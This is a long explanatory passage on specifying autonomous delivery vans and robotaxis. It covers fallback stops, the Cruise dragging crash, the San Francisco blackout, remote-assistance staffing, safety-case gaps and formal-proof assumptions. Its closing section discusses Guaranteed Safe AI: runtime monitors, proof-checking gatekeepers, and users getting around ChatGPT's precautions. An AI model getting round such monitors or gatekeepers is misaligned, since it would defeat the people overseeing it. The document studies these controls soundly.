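The van described so far has separate parts for detecting people, predicting their movements and choosing a path, and engineers can set requirements for what passes between them. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data directly into steering and speed commands. In 2022 Rueß and Burton mentioned an experimental Nvidia system of this kind as an exception to the usual division into parts. Tesla and the British company Wayve have since built their driving systems around such networks.

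In a pure end-to-end design, the network doesn't need an internal signal that represents a person, so engineers can't specify a miss rate for detecting people. They can still require the van to stop when somebody is in its path, but to test this they have to run the whole system on a track or in a simulator, because each steering command changes what the cameras see next. They also can't rely on the network's estimate of the gap to check the RSS following distance, since the network may not produce one.

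Faults in an end-to-end network are also harder to trace. In Tempe, investigators could read the changing labels in the car's records, and Uber could change the rule that discarded past positions. The network's developers would probably add similar scenes to the training data and retrain it. That can change how the van drives in unrelated situations, so they would have to repeat the earlier tests.

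Developers answer that fixed boundaries between parts lose useful information. The Tempe crash supports this. Uber's sensors had tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the prediction software lost her tracking history each time her label changed. A network trained as a whole might have learned to use that history, but its design would not guarantee this, so the developers would have to test for it.

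Another answer is to train the network to output a list of the objects it detects along with its driving commands, so that engineers can measure its miss rate again. However, a correct list doesn't prove that the driving commands depend on it. The network could list a pedestrian and still drive as if the road were empty.

If the network learns by reinforcement, designers state what it should do mainly through the reward. One end-to-end project, published in 2020 and included in the review by Knox and colleagues, set the right speed at each moment using the simulator's knowledge of traffic lights and obstacles, which the network could not access when tested. The collision penalty was one point, as much as the car could earn in a tenth of a second of good driving, although a crash also ended its chance to earn more.

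Developers can also judge the whole system by its record on the road. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that critics fault this figure for ignoring how difficult the driving was and how serious the outcome might have been. A cautious safety driver can also make the figure worse while preventing collisions. The delivery van has nobody aboard to take over, so its engineers could collect such figures only during earlier trials with a driver.

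Rueß and Burton describe a further option, in which a monitor built by conventional methods checks each proposed action and switches to a simpler, safe controller when necessary. The van's monitor could enforce the following distance and brake for any solid object that the laser scanner detects in the path. Engineers could specify both rules without defining a pedestrian. But the monitor might brake for steam, and it would not slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. To do that, it would have to recognise the child, so the engineers would again have to specify a detector.

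## Specifying what to do when the system cannot continue

A monitor can reject an autonomous van's unsafe plan only if the van has something safer to do instead. When a tyre bursts, for example, the van could stop at once, look for a side street or drive home slowly. The specification's writers have to choose the response in advance, and it nearly always ends with the van stopping.

### Why a stop counts as safe

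That stop is the van's minimal risk condition, and engineers call the driving that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre. In EU law, the European Commission defines the condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. A driverless vehicle must aim for this condition when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from driving properly, and after an accident.

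The definition relies on the assumption that a vehicle is safer stopped than moving. This is sound for collisions that the van might cause, because a stationary van can't run anyone over, however badly its detector is working. But the assumption also requires the surroundings to adapt to a stationary vehicle, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails*. Drivers can do that on a wide, straight street in daylight. They may not manage it if the van has stopped just beyond a blind bend, and a tram can't steer round the van at all.

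*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) notes that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition sets no acceptance criteria for a stop. The paper distinguishes parking outside the traffic lane from stopping in the vehicle's path, the only option when the vehicle can no longer steer, drive or detect well enough to park. ISO (2024) divides stops in traffic into those where the vehicle keeps to its lane and those where it simply goes straight. A vehicle may also be able to keep driving with reduced ability, which engineers call limping.

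| Option | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Traffic behind hits the van or can't get past |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, motor, and detection ahead, behind and to the side | The van hits somebody on the way to the kerb |
| Continue slowly | Nearly everything, with enough detection range to stop in time | The fault gets worse, or the van meets something it can no longer detect |

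The best option depends on where the system is and why it cannot continue. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a fast road, which might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might have to stop immediately.

Suppose a fault cuts the range at which the delivery van can reliably detect people to six metres. At 18 km/h the van needs five metres to stop, so it could still creep to a side street 200 metres away in 40 seconds. Whether it should depends on how long it would otherwise block the lane. Say that a van standing in traffic has a 1 in 100,000 chance per minute of causing a collision, and that creeping away has a 1 in 10,000 chance in total. Staying put is then safer only if somebody can clear the van within ten minutes.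 Nobody has measured these rates for the van, but engineers can't choose the safer manoeuvre without knowing how quickly help will arrive.

How hard the van brakes also matters. EU law requires manufacturers to aim for no more than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. Suppose the van and the vehicle behind it are both travelling at 54 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. That driver needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision if the van also brakes at 5, but 17 metres is enough if the van brakes at 4.

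An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping. A drone with several propellers can hover, but only while its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. The Amazon drones in Oregon switched off their motors in mid-air, a state that is safe for a parked vehicle. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres would last less than four seconds and end at about 130 km/h.

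The fallback for an aircraft is therefore to fly somewhere it can land. Suppose a delivery drone keeps enough battery in reserve to fly for four minutes at 15 metres per second. It can cover 3.6 km in still air, but only 1.2 km against a wind of 10 metres per second. In that wind it must never be more than 1.2 km from a place to land, and it needs some way to check that nobody is standing there. The fallback thus restricts every flight, including those on which nothing goes wrong.

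### Minimal, attainable and mitigated

In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith found a circularity in SAE's definition, which allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. If the term means whatever state the system can still reach, every system that can stop always reaches it. A developer whose car can only stop in its own lane could call that a minimal risk condition and describe the car as Level 4. Yet a car that stops in its lane when the human fails to take over is the standard example of Level 3.

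Smith proposes two terms. The *attainable* condition is the best state the vehicle can reach with its driving system as it is now. The *expected* condition is the state that a working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. Reaching the expected condition normally means stopping outside the traffic lanes.

If the van's driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no driving system could get it to the kerb, so stopping in the lane is both the best it can do and what is expected of it. If a deer smashes the laser scanner and the van can't tell whether its way to the kerb is clear, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But a working system would have pulled over, so this stop counts as a failure. Engineers could write this distinction into a requirement, for example by requiring 99 of every 100 stops caused by a sensor fault to end outside the traffic lanes.

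The main difficulty, which Smith acknowledges, is deciding which parts belong to the driving system and which to the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The decision is especially hard for a van built without a driver's seat, where one company may have designed all the parts together.

One amendment to the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Minimal" implies that no available state carries less risk, while "mitigated" implies only that the vehicle has reduced the risk. The new word is more accurate for a van stranded in a bus lane, but it is a weaker claim about safety. Smith, who has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard, calls the change "unfortunate" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*.

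The physical state is much the same under either name. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's performance requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, SAE proposed clarifying that vehicles with no human to fall back on must also aim for a safe location when they leave their operating domain. That comes closer to Smith's minimum, although requiring a vehicle to aim for a safe location is less strict than requiring it to reach one.

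### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A vehicle can also do harm by moving to a better place to stop. In San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. Cruise commissioned an outside review, for which the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes.

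Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. The car braked hard and steered to the right but struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), a speed reported by Smart Cities Dive. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid this first impact. The car's software could track a pedestrian in the next lane but could not recognise that another vehicle was about to hit her.

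Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives Exponent's account of the next few seconds. The woman fell out of view of the laser scanner's object detection, and the car's left wheel ran over her before the car halted. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, although she had been in front of the car. The car drove forward about six metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her underneath, instead of staying where it was.

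The car was trying to pull over to the kerb. Because its estimated position was wrong, the software did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's legs were partly in view of a camera as the car moved, but the software did not detect her. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the rule behind the manoeuvre. After a collision, one part of the software chose between pulling over and remaining stationary, based on who else was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases it chose to pull over, which clears the road and protects passengers from a second crash. In this collision, pulling over was the wrong response, chosen because the software had wrongly assessed what had happened.

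### Two faults in one manoeuvre

The perception error and the fallback rule are separate faults, and correcting either could have prevented the dragging. The next table compares Cruise's rule with a stricter one, under which the car may not move after any collision until somebody confirms that the space around and beneath it is clear.

| How the software classifies the collision | Cruise's rule | Stricter rule |
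|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as a frontal impact with a pedestrian | The car stays still | The car stays still |
| Wrongly, as a side impact | The car pulls over and drags her | The car stays still |

A better detector would reduce the number of collisions in the bottom row, but no detector will eliminate them. Cruise's rule was safe only if the software classified every serious collision correctly. A crash makes correct classification harder because it can damage sensors, block their view and put people in places where nobody normally is.

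The rule also required too little evidence before the car moved. Blocking a lane for ten minutes is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but dragging a person may kill them. If engineers consider dragging someone 100,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 can't provide that assurance, and neither can a scanner that detects nobody but has no view of the ground beneath the bumper.

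The software had also tracked the woman moments earlier. If it had been required to keep accounting for anyone it had tracked, it would have treated her location as unknown, and the van's fallback rule could forbid any movement while a tracked person's location is unknown.

Koopman suggests that after the crash with a pedestrian, the Cruise car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Confirmation has to come first because the car, at its top speed, needed less than two seconds to cover six metres, too little time for remote staff to understand the situation and object. But remote staff see only what the vehicle's sensors capture, and Fortune (2024) reports that an exhaustive investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote team saw that evening. If a vehicle has no camera covering its underside, someone in the street has to give the confirmation.

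Existing rules only partly address this. EU law requires a vehicle to aim to stop after an accident and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, ending in the safest possible place given the traffic and road layout. It does not mention the possibility that a person is under the vehicle. The vehicle may resume normal operation once its own checks confirm that it is in a safe state, but every sensor and brake could pass those checks while someone is still underneath.

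The draft UN rules were stricter, requiring vehicles to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted in comments to NHTSA by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers. The Alliance objected that this seems to assume an agent will be nearby, when emergency services in parts of the United States take far longer to arrive. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a dark, fast road, where a stationary car may cause another crash. It is weaker for the van's city streets, where traffic is slow and a passer-by can look under the van and speak to the remote centre through an intercom.

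Road testing would probably not have exposed the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the delivery van's average speed of 30 km/h, a fleet of 100 vans would have one such collision about every 1.2 to 12 years. An STPA team could have found the fault at a desk by asking when the command "pull over" is harmful.

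Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. The company wrote that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report describes the remedy only as a change to the collision detection subsystem, which both classified the impact and chose the response. The change might have corrected how the subsystem classified this kind of collision, the rule it used to choose a response, or both. If Cruise corrected only the classification, a safe response to an unfamiliar crash would still depend on the subsystem classifying it correctly.

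### When the stopped vehicle is the problem

A rule that keeps vehicles in place can harm people too. Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of driverless vehicles causing trouble, often by standing still. In Austin, Texas, one stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The vehicle obstructed an ambulance crew until responders steered it out of the way by hand. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow streets and could not clear the road. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

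The reports came from news stories, a city transport agency, a court case and a legislative hearing, which supplied five of the 11 entries in the review's table. People file such reports when a stop causes trouble, not when it prevents a crash, so the collection can't show how often stopping does harm or whether it does more harm than good. In four of the entries, including the Cruise crash and a car that drove away from police officers, the complaint was that the vehicle had moved.

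The cases are better evidence of the kinds of harm a specification has to cover. Several involved people with authority over the road, such as police officers and fire crews, who expected a vehicle to respond to a wave or a shout. The review recommends teaching vehicles to recognise such instructions and letting people guide them during an incident. This would have helped the Austin ambulance crew if the vehicle could still drive, but it would not help with a vehicle that has no working steering.

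Better counts may be slow to arrive. The UN rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation leaves undefined. Under this rule, a manufacturer would not have to report a van that reached the condition by stopping across the entrance to a fire station.

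### Getting moving again

Rules for leaving a minimal risk condition are much less detailed than rules for reaching one. *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Wolfgang Kröger and Leon Brettin, 2026) examines this gap for privately owned cars. EU law allows a vehicle to leave the condition when its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. It gives no procedure for a cause that persists, or for a partial failure such as the loss of a backup power supply.

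The rules also differ on who decides whether the van can resume its journey. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to take part. If the van parks because of a cloudburst, EU law would let it drive on by itself when the rain stops, but the ISO standard would require someone at the remote centre to agree. This difference is small for one van, but if the same cloudburst stops 800 vans, staff at the remote centre have 800 decisions to make.

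The researchers listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from black ice to a passenger grabbing the controls. For five of them they drew scenario trees, in which yes-or-no questions lead from the cause of the stop to different outcomes. In most cases the car could stop safely, but moving it afterwards was harder. If a remote operator tries to move a damaged car from a motorway lane to the hard shoulder, the connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have got used to the car being stationary may not expect it to move.

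The operator might therefore have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin drew up the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and gave the branches no probabilities, so the trees don't show how often an operator would face that choice. The trees are still a useful source of questions that the van's specification should answer.

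One of their suggestions is to keep a vehicle out of any place where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if it can drive there well. This applies the drone's restriction to road vehicles. The van's domain already excludes tunnels and railway crossings. By this reasoning, its engineers might also exclude the single-lane street that ambulances use to reach the hospital, or allow the van there only at certain hours.

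### Advice from a distance

Somebody has to answer the questions the van can't settle alone. EU law calls this person a remote intervention operator and allows them to confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes while stationary, change its route, or ask it to stop. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. But the operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle", and the driving system must carry out every movement. The delivery van's staff can only answer requests, so the van has to propose the move itself. At 6 km/h, it would take 72 seconds to reach a gap between parked cars 120 metres away.

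A poor connection is much less of a problem for remote advice than for remote driving. If the video reaches the remote centre half a second late, a person steering the van at 54 km/h sees the road from 7.5 metres behind the van's actual position. An adviser's approval of a path over a solid line can safely arrive several seconds late, provided the van checks the path again before it moves.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the van can reject the advice. Smith raises the possibility that remote staff can reach a vehicle but can't recommend anything its software will accept. A driver who disagreed with a dispatcher could explain why, or get out and look. The van's specification needs another way to end the deadlock, such as sending a technician after two rejected plans. EU law allows a person to move a vehicle at walking pace with a hand-held control if they are within ten metres and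 can see it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as human drivers should, as a four-way stop where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also send a request to a remote worker to confirm this choice.

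Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage also caused a surge of requests for confirmation and then a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to the depots in waves. Tow-truck operators told Axios that they had been removing Waymo's cars for hours. The mayor said he had heard of cars blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

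At first, experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections. Smith considered that possibility too, along with the possibilities that cars had rejected the advice they received or that the system had queued and assigned requests poorly. Waymo's account suggests that the queue was the problem, though local gaps in mobile coverage could have made it worse. The 7,000 crossings show that the software could handle dark signals, but the success rate is unknown because Waymo did not publish the number of crossings at which a car got stuck.

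Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and found that they worked during smaller outages. They relied on the assumption that the remote centre would answer quickly. This held for a small fleet on an ordinary day, but failed once the fleet had grown and all the cars sent the same request at once, even though the cars' driving had not changed.

Waymo plans to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars will then send fewer requests to remote workers, which will shorten the queues. But any mistakes the workers would have caught through those requests will now go through, so Waymo needs evidence that such mistakes are rare enough. Smith adds that if a vehicle pauses in a traffic lane until a person helps, where a human driver would not pause, it is arguably a Level 3 vehicle whose human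 is in a remote office.

### Eight hundred vans with the same question

A simple formula gives the number of remote staff that a fleet keeps busy:

staff busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request.

Suppose the delivery company now runs 800 vans. On an ordinary day, each van sends one help request every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet therefore sends 400 requests an hour, which keeps about 3.3 people busy (400 × 30/3,600). In a blackout, each van sends six requests an hour, and each takes 60 seconds to answer because the junctions are crowded and confusing. The fleet then sends 4,800 requests an hour, which keeps 80 people busy. The work increases by a factor of 24 because there are twelve times as many requests and each takes twice as long.

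Even on an ordinary day, the company needs more people than the average load requires, because requests arrive in clusters. If they arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives these waits.

| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 33% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 2 seconds |

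Six people seem to be enough while nearly half their time is free, but they can't keep up once the lights go out. At 60 seconds per request, they can answer only six requests a minute, while the fleet starts by making 80. Waiting vans make no further requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but about 500 vans are standing still after ten minutes and about 720 after half an hour. The queue levels off at 740 vans, each waiting about two hours, with about 54 driving and six getting an answer.

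The company could keep 80 people on duty at all times, but on ordinary days more than 70 of them would have nothing to do. It could train office staff to help in an emergency, as long as they can get to a screen within minutes and the same power cut hasn't closed the office. It could also handle requests from many vans with one decision, such as treating every dark signal in a district as a four-way stop. This saves a great deal of time, but a wrong decision affects hundreds of vans at once, including those at junctions where a police officer is directing traffic.

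The remaining option is to run fewer vans. In the blackout, each van needs a tenth of a person's time, so six people can support at most 60. The other 740 have to park early, while traffic is still moving and they can still reach a kerb. Parked end to end at seven metres each, they would occupy more than five kilometres of kerb. Kröger and Brettin warn that fleets may not find enough room for several vehicles to pull over together.

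The order of the answers also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the van at the front of a line is fifth in the queue for help, the four behind it cannot act on their answers until it moves. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival would also leave a van blocking an ambulance until its turn came. The remote centre therefore has to see where the vans are relative to one another and to the emergency services.

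The van's specification needs at least the following requirements for the people at a distance. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Staffing | Enough trained staff are on duty to answer 90% of ordinary requests within ten seconds; if staff are absent, fewer vans go out |
| Delay | An approval expires after five seconds, or at once if anyone enters the approved path; after 30 seconds without an answer, the van leaves the traffic lane if it can do so safely alone |
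| Lost connection | The van can reach a parking place outside the traffic lanes with no outside help; after a collision that may involve a person, it stays still instead |
| Simultaneous demand | When 20 vans are waiting, no new journeys begin and vans near free parking places use them; staff first answer any van that blocks an emergency vehicle |

By the earlier figures, meeting the staffing requirement takes six people. Approvals expire quickly because a pedestrian can walk seven metres in five seconds, so a road that was empty at the time of approval may not stay empty for long. Together, the two halves of the connection requirement can leave a van stranded across a lane after a minor bump, with nobody able to tell it that the way is clear. The engineers accept this because otherwise the van could repeat the Cruise manoeuvre.

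A power cut can cause a surge of demand and then cut off all 800 vans at once when the phone masts' batteries run out. An engineer who assumed that vans lose contact independently would miss this. If each van is out of contact for one minute in every thousand, on average fewer than one of the 800 is out of contact at any moment, and the engineer would conclude that stopped vans never fill a street. A second mobile network helps if the first company's equipment fails, but not if the power fails at a substation that supplies both companies' masts.

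The delivery company can test its remote centre by sending it 4,800 simulated requests in an hour. It would need the city's help to find out whether hundreds of vans could park without a connection and leave room for fire engines. After the blackout, Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

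## Judging a safety case that rests on the specification

The van's specification now covers braking, detection, places to stop and the staff at the remote centre. Somebody still has to decide, mainly from the safety case, whether a van that meets the specification is safe enough to carry parcels. Most of the evidence in the safety case comes from checking the van against the specification. If the specification omits something, the tests usually omit it too, and the results look just as good.

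### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the van stops for people in its path". Evidence includes test results, calculations and driving records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Real safety cases are long. The preliminary version of one for a system that tracks traffic on airport surfaces ran to 200 pages, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024). Researchers like to draw these arguments as diagrams, but companies typically write them as ordinary text.

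Suppose the main claim for the van is that it causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on the city's streets. A very small safety case might support this claim with four narrower ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the conditions that lengthen the stopping distance | Hazard analysis of every row in the domain table | Every condition found has a requirement |
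| The van stops in time for a person 35 metres ahead | 2,000 braking tests on a track | 2,000 passes |
| The tests cover the operational design domain | Count of the pairs of conditions tested | 3,040 out of 3,040 |
| The van's software notices when the van leaves its domain | Logs from 50,000 hours of trials with a safety driver | Correct response to every recorded exit |

The argument is that a van which is safe inside its domain, and which notices when it leaves, is safe in the city.

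### A trail of diesel

A lorry could leak diesel along a warm, dry street. Like the earlier patch of oil, the diesel would pass every check in the domain table, because the van estimates grip only from temperature, rain and wheel slip. On diesel, the van might slow at only 1.5 metres per second squared, half the minimum its domain allows. If a person then stepped out 35 metres ahead, the van would brake as specified and hit them at 43 km/h.

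None of the evidence in the table reveals this. The analysts worked through the domain table row by row, and no row mentions spills. The track tests used dry, wet and cold asphalt. The trial vans may have crossed diesel dozens of times, but the road was warm and dry and the wheels weren't slipping, so the software logged those stretches as normal driving.

The coverage figure is especially misleading because it leaves out conditions that nobody has thought to list. If the engineers add a row for what is on the road surface, with the values clean, oily, muddy and leaf-covered, the number of pairs rises by 320 to 3,360. The old tests all used a clean surface, so they cover only 80 of the new pairs, and coverage falls from 100% to 93%.

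Sivakumar and colleagues use the term "assurance deficits" for gaps in a safety case's claims, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. Here the test reports are accurate, so checking them for mistakes will not reveal the fault. The fault is in the reasoning, which assumes that the list includes every condition that matters, so a gap in the specification becomes an assurance deficit.

### Where the deaths occur

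A rare omission can account for nearly all of a system's risk. Suppose that diesel and all the other unlisted conditions together make up 0.01% of the van's driving, or one hour in 10,000. Inside the specified conditions the van causes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Outside them it causes 10⁻², or one death in 100 hours. The overall rate is

0.9999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.0001 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour.

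In its specified conditions, the van's death rate is a tenth of the maximum that the main claim allows. Its overall death rate is ten times that maximum, and 99% of the deaths happen in conditions that the safety case doesn't mention.

| Change to the van | Deaths per hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| No deaths at all inside the specified conditions | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| Half as much driving outside them | 0.51 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
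| Half the death rate outside them | 0.51 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |

More testing inside the specified conditions can only improve the term that is already small. To make the main claim true, the engineers would have to cut the driving outside those conditions to about one hour in 110,000, or make that driving about eleven times safer.

Early experience on the road might not expose the problem either. A fleet of 100 vans operates for 438,000 hours a year, about 44 of them outside the specified conditions. The fleet has a 64% chance of going a year without a death. By the rule of three, such a year only shows that the death rate is probably below 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so it can't distinguish this van from one that meets the claim.

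These rates are invented, and nobody knows the two figures for unlisted conditions for a real van. Engineers who can't put a limit on those figures could narrow the main claim to the specified conditions, where it would be true. But on Koopman and Widen's view, such a safety case is incomplete.

### What a proof carries over

Engineers can replace some of the track tests with a mathematical proof. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate what such a proof establishes from what people want to know. Slightly simplified, their formula is

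(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and A ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is a mathematical model of the system, x is material that engineers prepared beforehand, such as training data, and Ĝ is the guarantee they have proved about m and x. On the right, w is the real system, e is its surroundings and G is the guarantee in the real world. If the assumptions A are all true, the guarantee carries over from the model to the real system. If any of them is false, the proof is still valid but gives no reason to trust the van.

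The proof behind the van's following distance assumes that the van can always brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is false when there is diesel on the road. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks similarly assumed that the five inputs were correct.

To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, published from 2014 to 2024. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label.

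| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model, including any neural networks | 53.8% |
| Surroundings, people, faults, and tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of those labels, but safety guarantees relied on assumptions about perception less often than performance guarantees did. Researchers rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks and mostly treated a network as just another mathematical function. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in a particular set of states.

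An explicit assumption about sensing can change the answer considerably. One surveyed paper, by Yang, proves safety provided that no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any run of a given length. Suppose the van measures its gap to the car in front ten times a second and may lose up to three measurements in any ten. It might then learn of a dangerous gap 0.3 seconds late, which raises its response time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. With the earlier values, the minimum gap grows from 27.8 to 36.7 metres, so a proof with an unstated assumption of perfect measurements would leave the van about nine metres too close.

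A safety proof also depends on whether engineers state its assumptions as fixed limits or as probabilities. Assuming that "the distance error never exceeds 2 metres" makes the proof simple, but this is probably false for a learned detector. It might be true that "the error exceeds 2 metres for fewer than one person in 100,000", but a proof based on that assumption can only give a probability of safety. Li and colleagues found that researchers often used fixed limits where they could have stated probabilities, which makes it hard to tell how much uncertainty remains.

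The survey covers research papers, not the safety cases of products. It also excluded research on human-machine interaction, scheduling and security, which partly explains why it found few assumptions about human behaviour and timing. It is good evidence that readers of a published proof often can't find the conditions a tester would need to check, but it doesn't measure how many of the unstated assumptions are false.

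### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to prove that those systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in such systems. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. It adds that a driverless car's record of safe driving may stop being a good guide to its future safety if people start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars.

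Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the model.

In the notation W, S ⊢ R, the world model is W, and the "safety specification" is closer to the requirement R than to the specification S. The definition of "guaranteed safe" requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. A van whose world model omitted diesel would therefore not count as guaranteed safe, but its proof would look the same as the proof for a van that did.

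Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges to support the case for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because materials and inspection improved over the same period and bridge engineers had a fairly clear idea of what a bridge must not do.

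Critics think the world model and the specification are the hard part. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asked what the guarantee is worth if the world model is wrong. Another pointed out that a specification of acceptable outcomes leaves out much that people care about, so a system could satisfy it in ways nobody wants. For example, a van that blocks a street all day satisfies a limit on collisions.

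Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answered such objections on the forum LessWrong (Ammann, 2025, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). Ammann mainly argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 10 or 49. If a model allows for at least everything that can really happen, a proof of safety in the model also holds in the world. Computer scientists call such a model a sound over-approximation.

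This would help with the diesel. Suppose the engineers stop listing causes of poor grip and assume only that the van can always slow at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. To stop within 30 metres, it must stay below about 31 km/h on every street, in all weathers. The proof covers diesel, mud and wet leaves, even though the engineers listed none of them. If they also want to cover a patch of ice on which the van can slow at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 19 km/h.

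Critics answer that a model that allows for everything would prove only that the van should stay in the depot. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. Another asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation by an advanced AI system would need. That objection is strong for a system that talks to people but weaker for a van's brakes, whose physical limits engineers can measure. Even for brakes, an over-approximation protects only against extreme values of something already in the model. A model with no variable for a person underneath the vehicle would not have prevented the Cruise dragging, however cautious its figures for grip.

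Ammann also recommends comparing the world model with incoming data while the system runs, and switching to a trusted backup when they disagree. The same critic replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but monitoring makes sense when the guarantee depends on assumptions, because it can catch some of them failing.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposed in the same discussion that an AI system of any complexity could submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification. A simple gatekeeper would check the proof before letting the plan take effect. Omohundro expected AI to make such proofs much easier to produce, and it has since done so. This weakens the old objection that formal proof takes too much expert labour.

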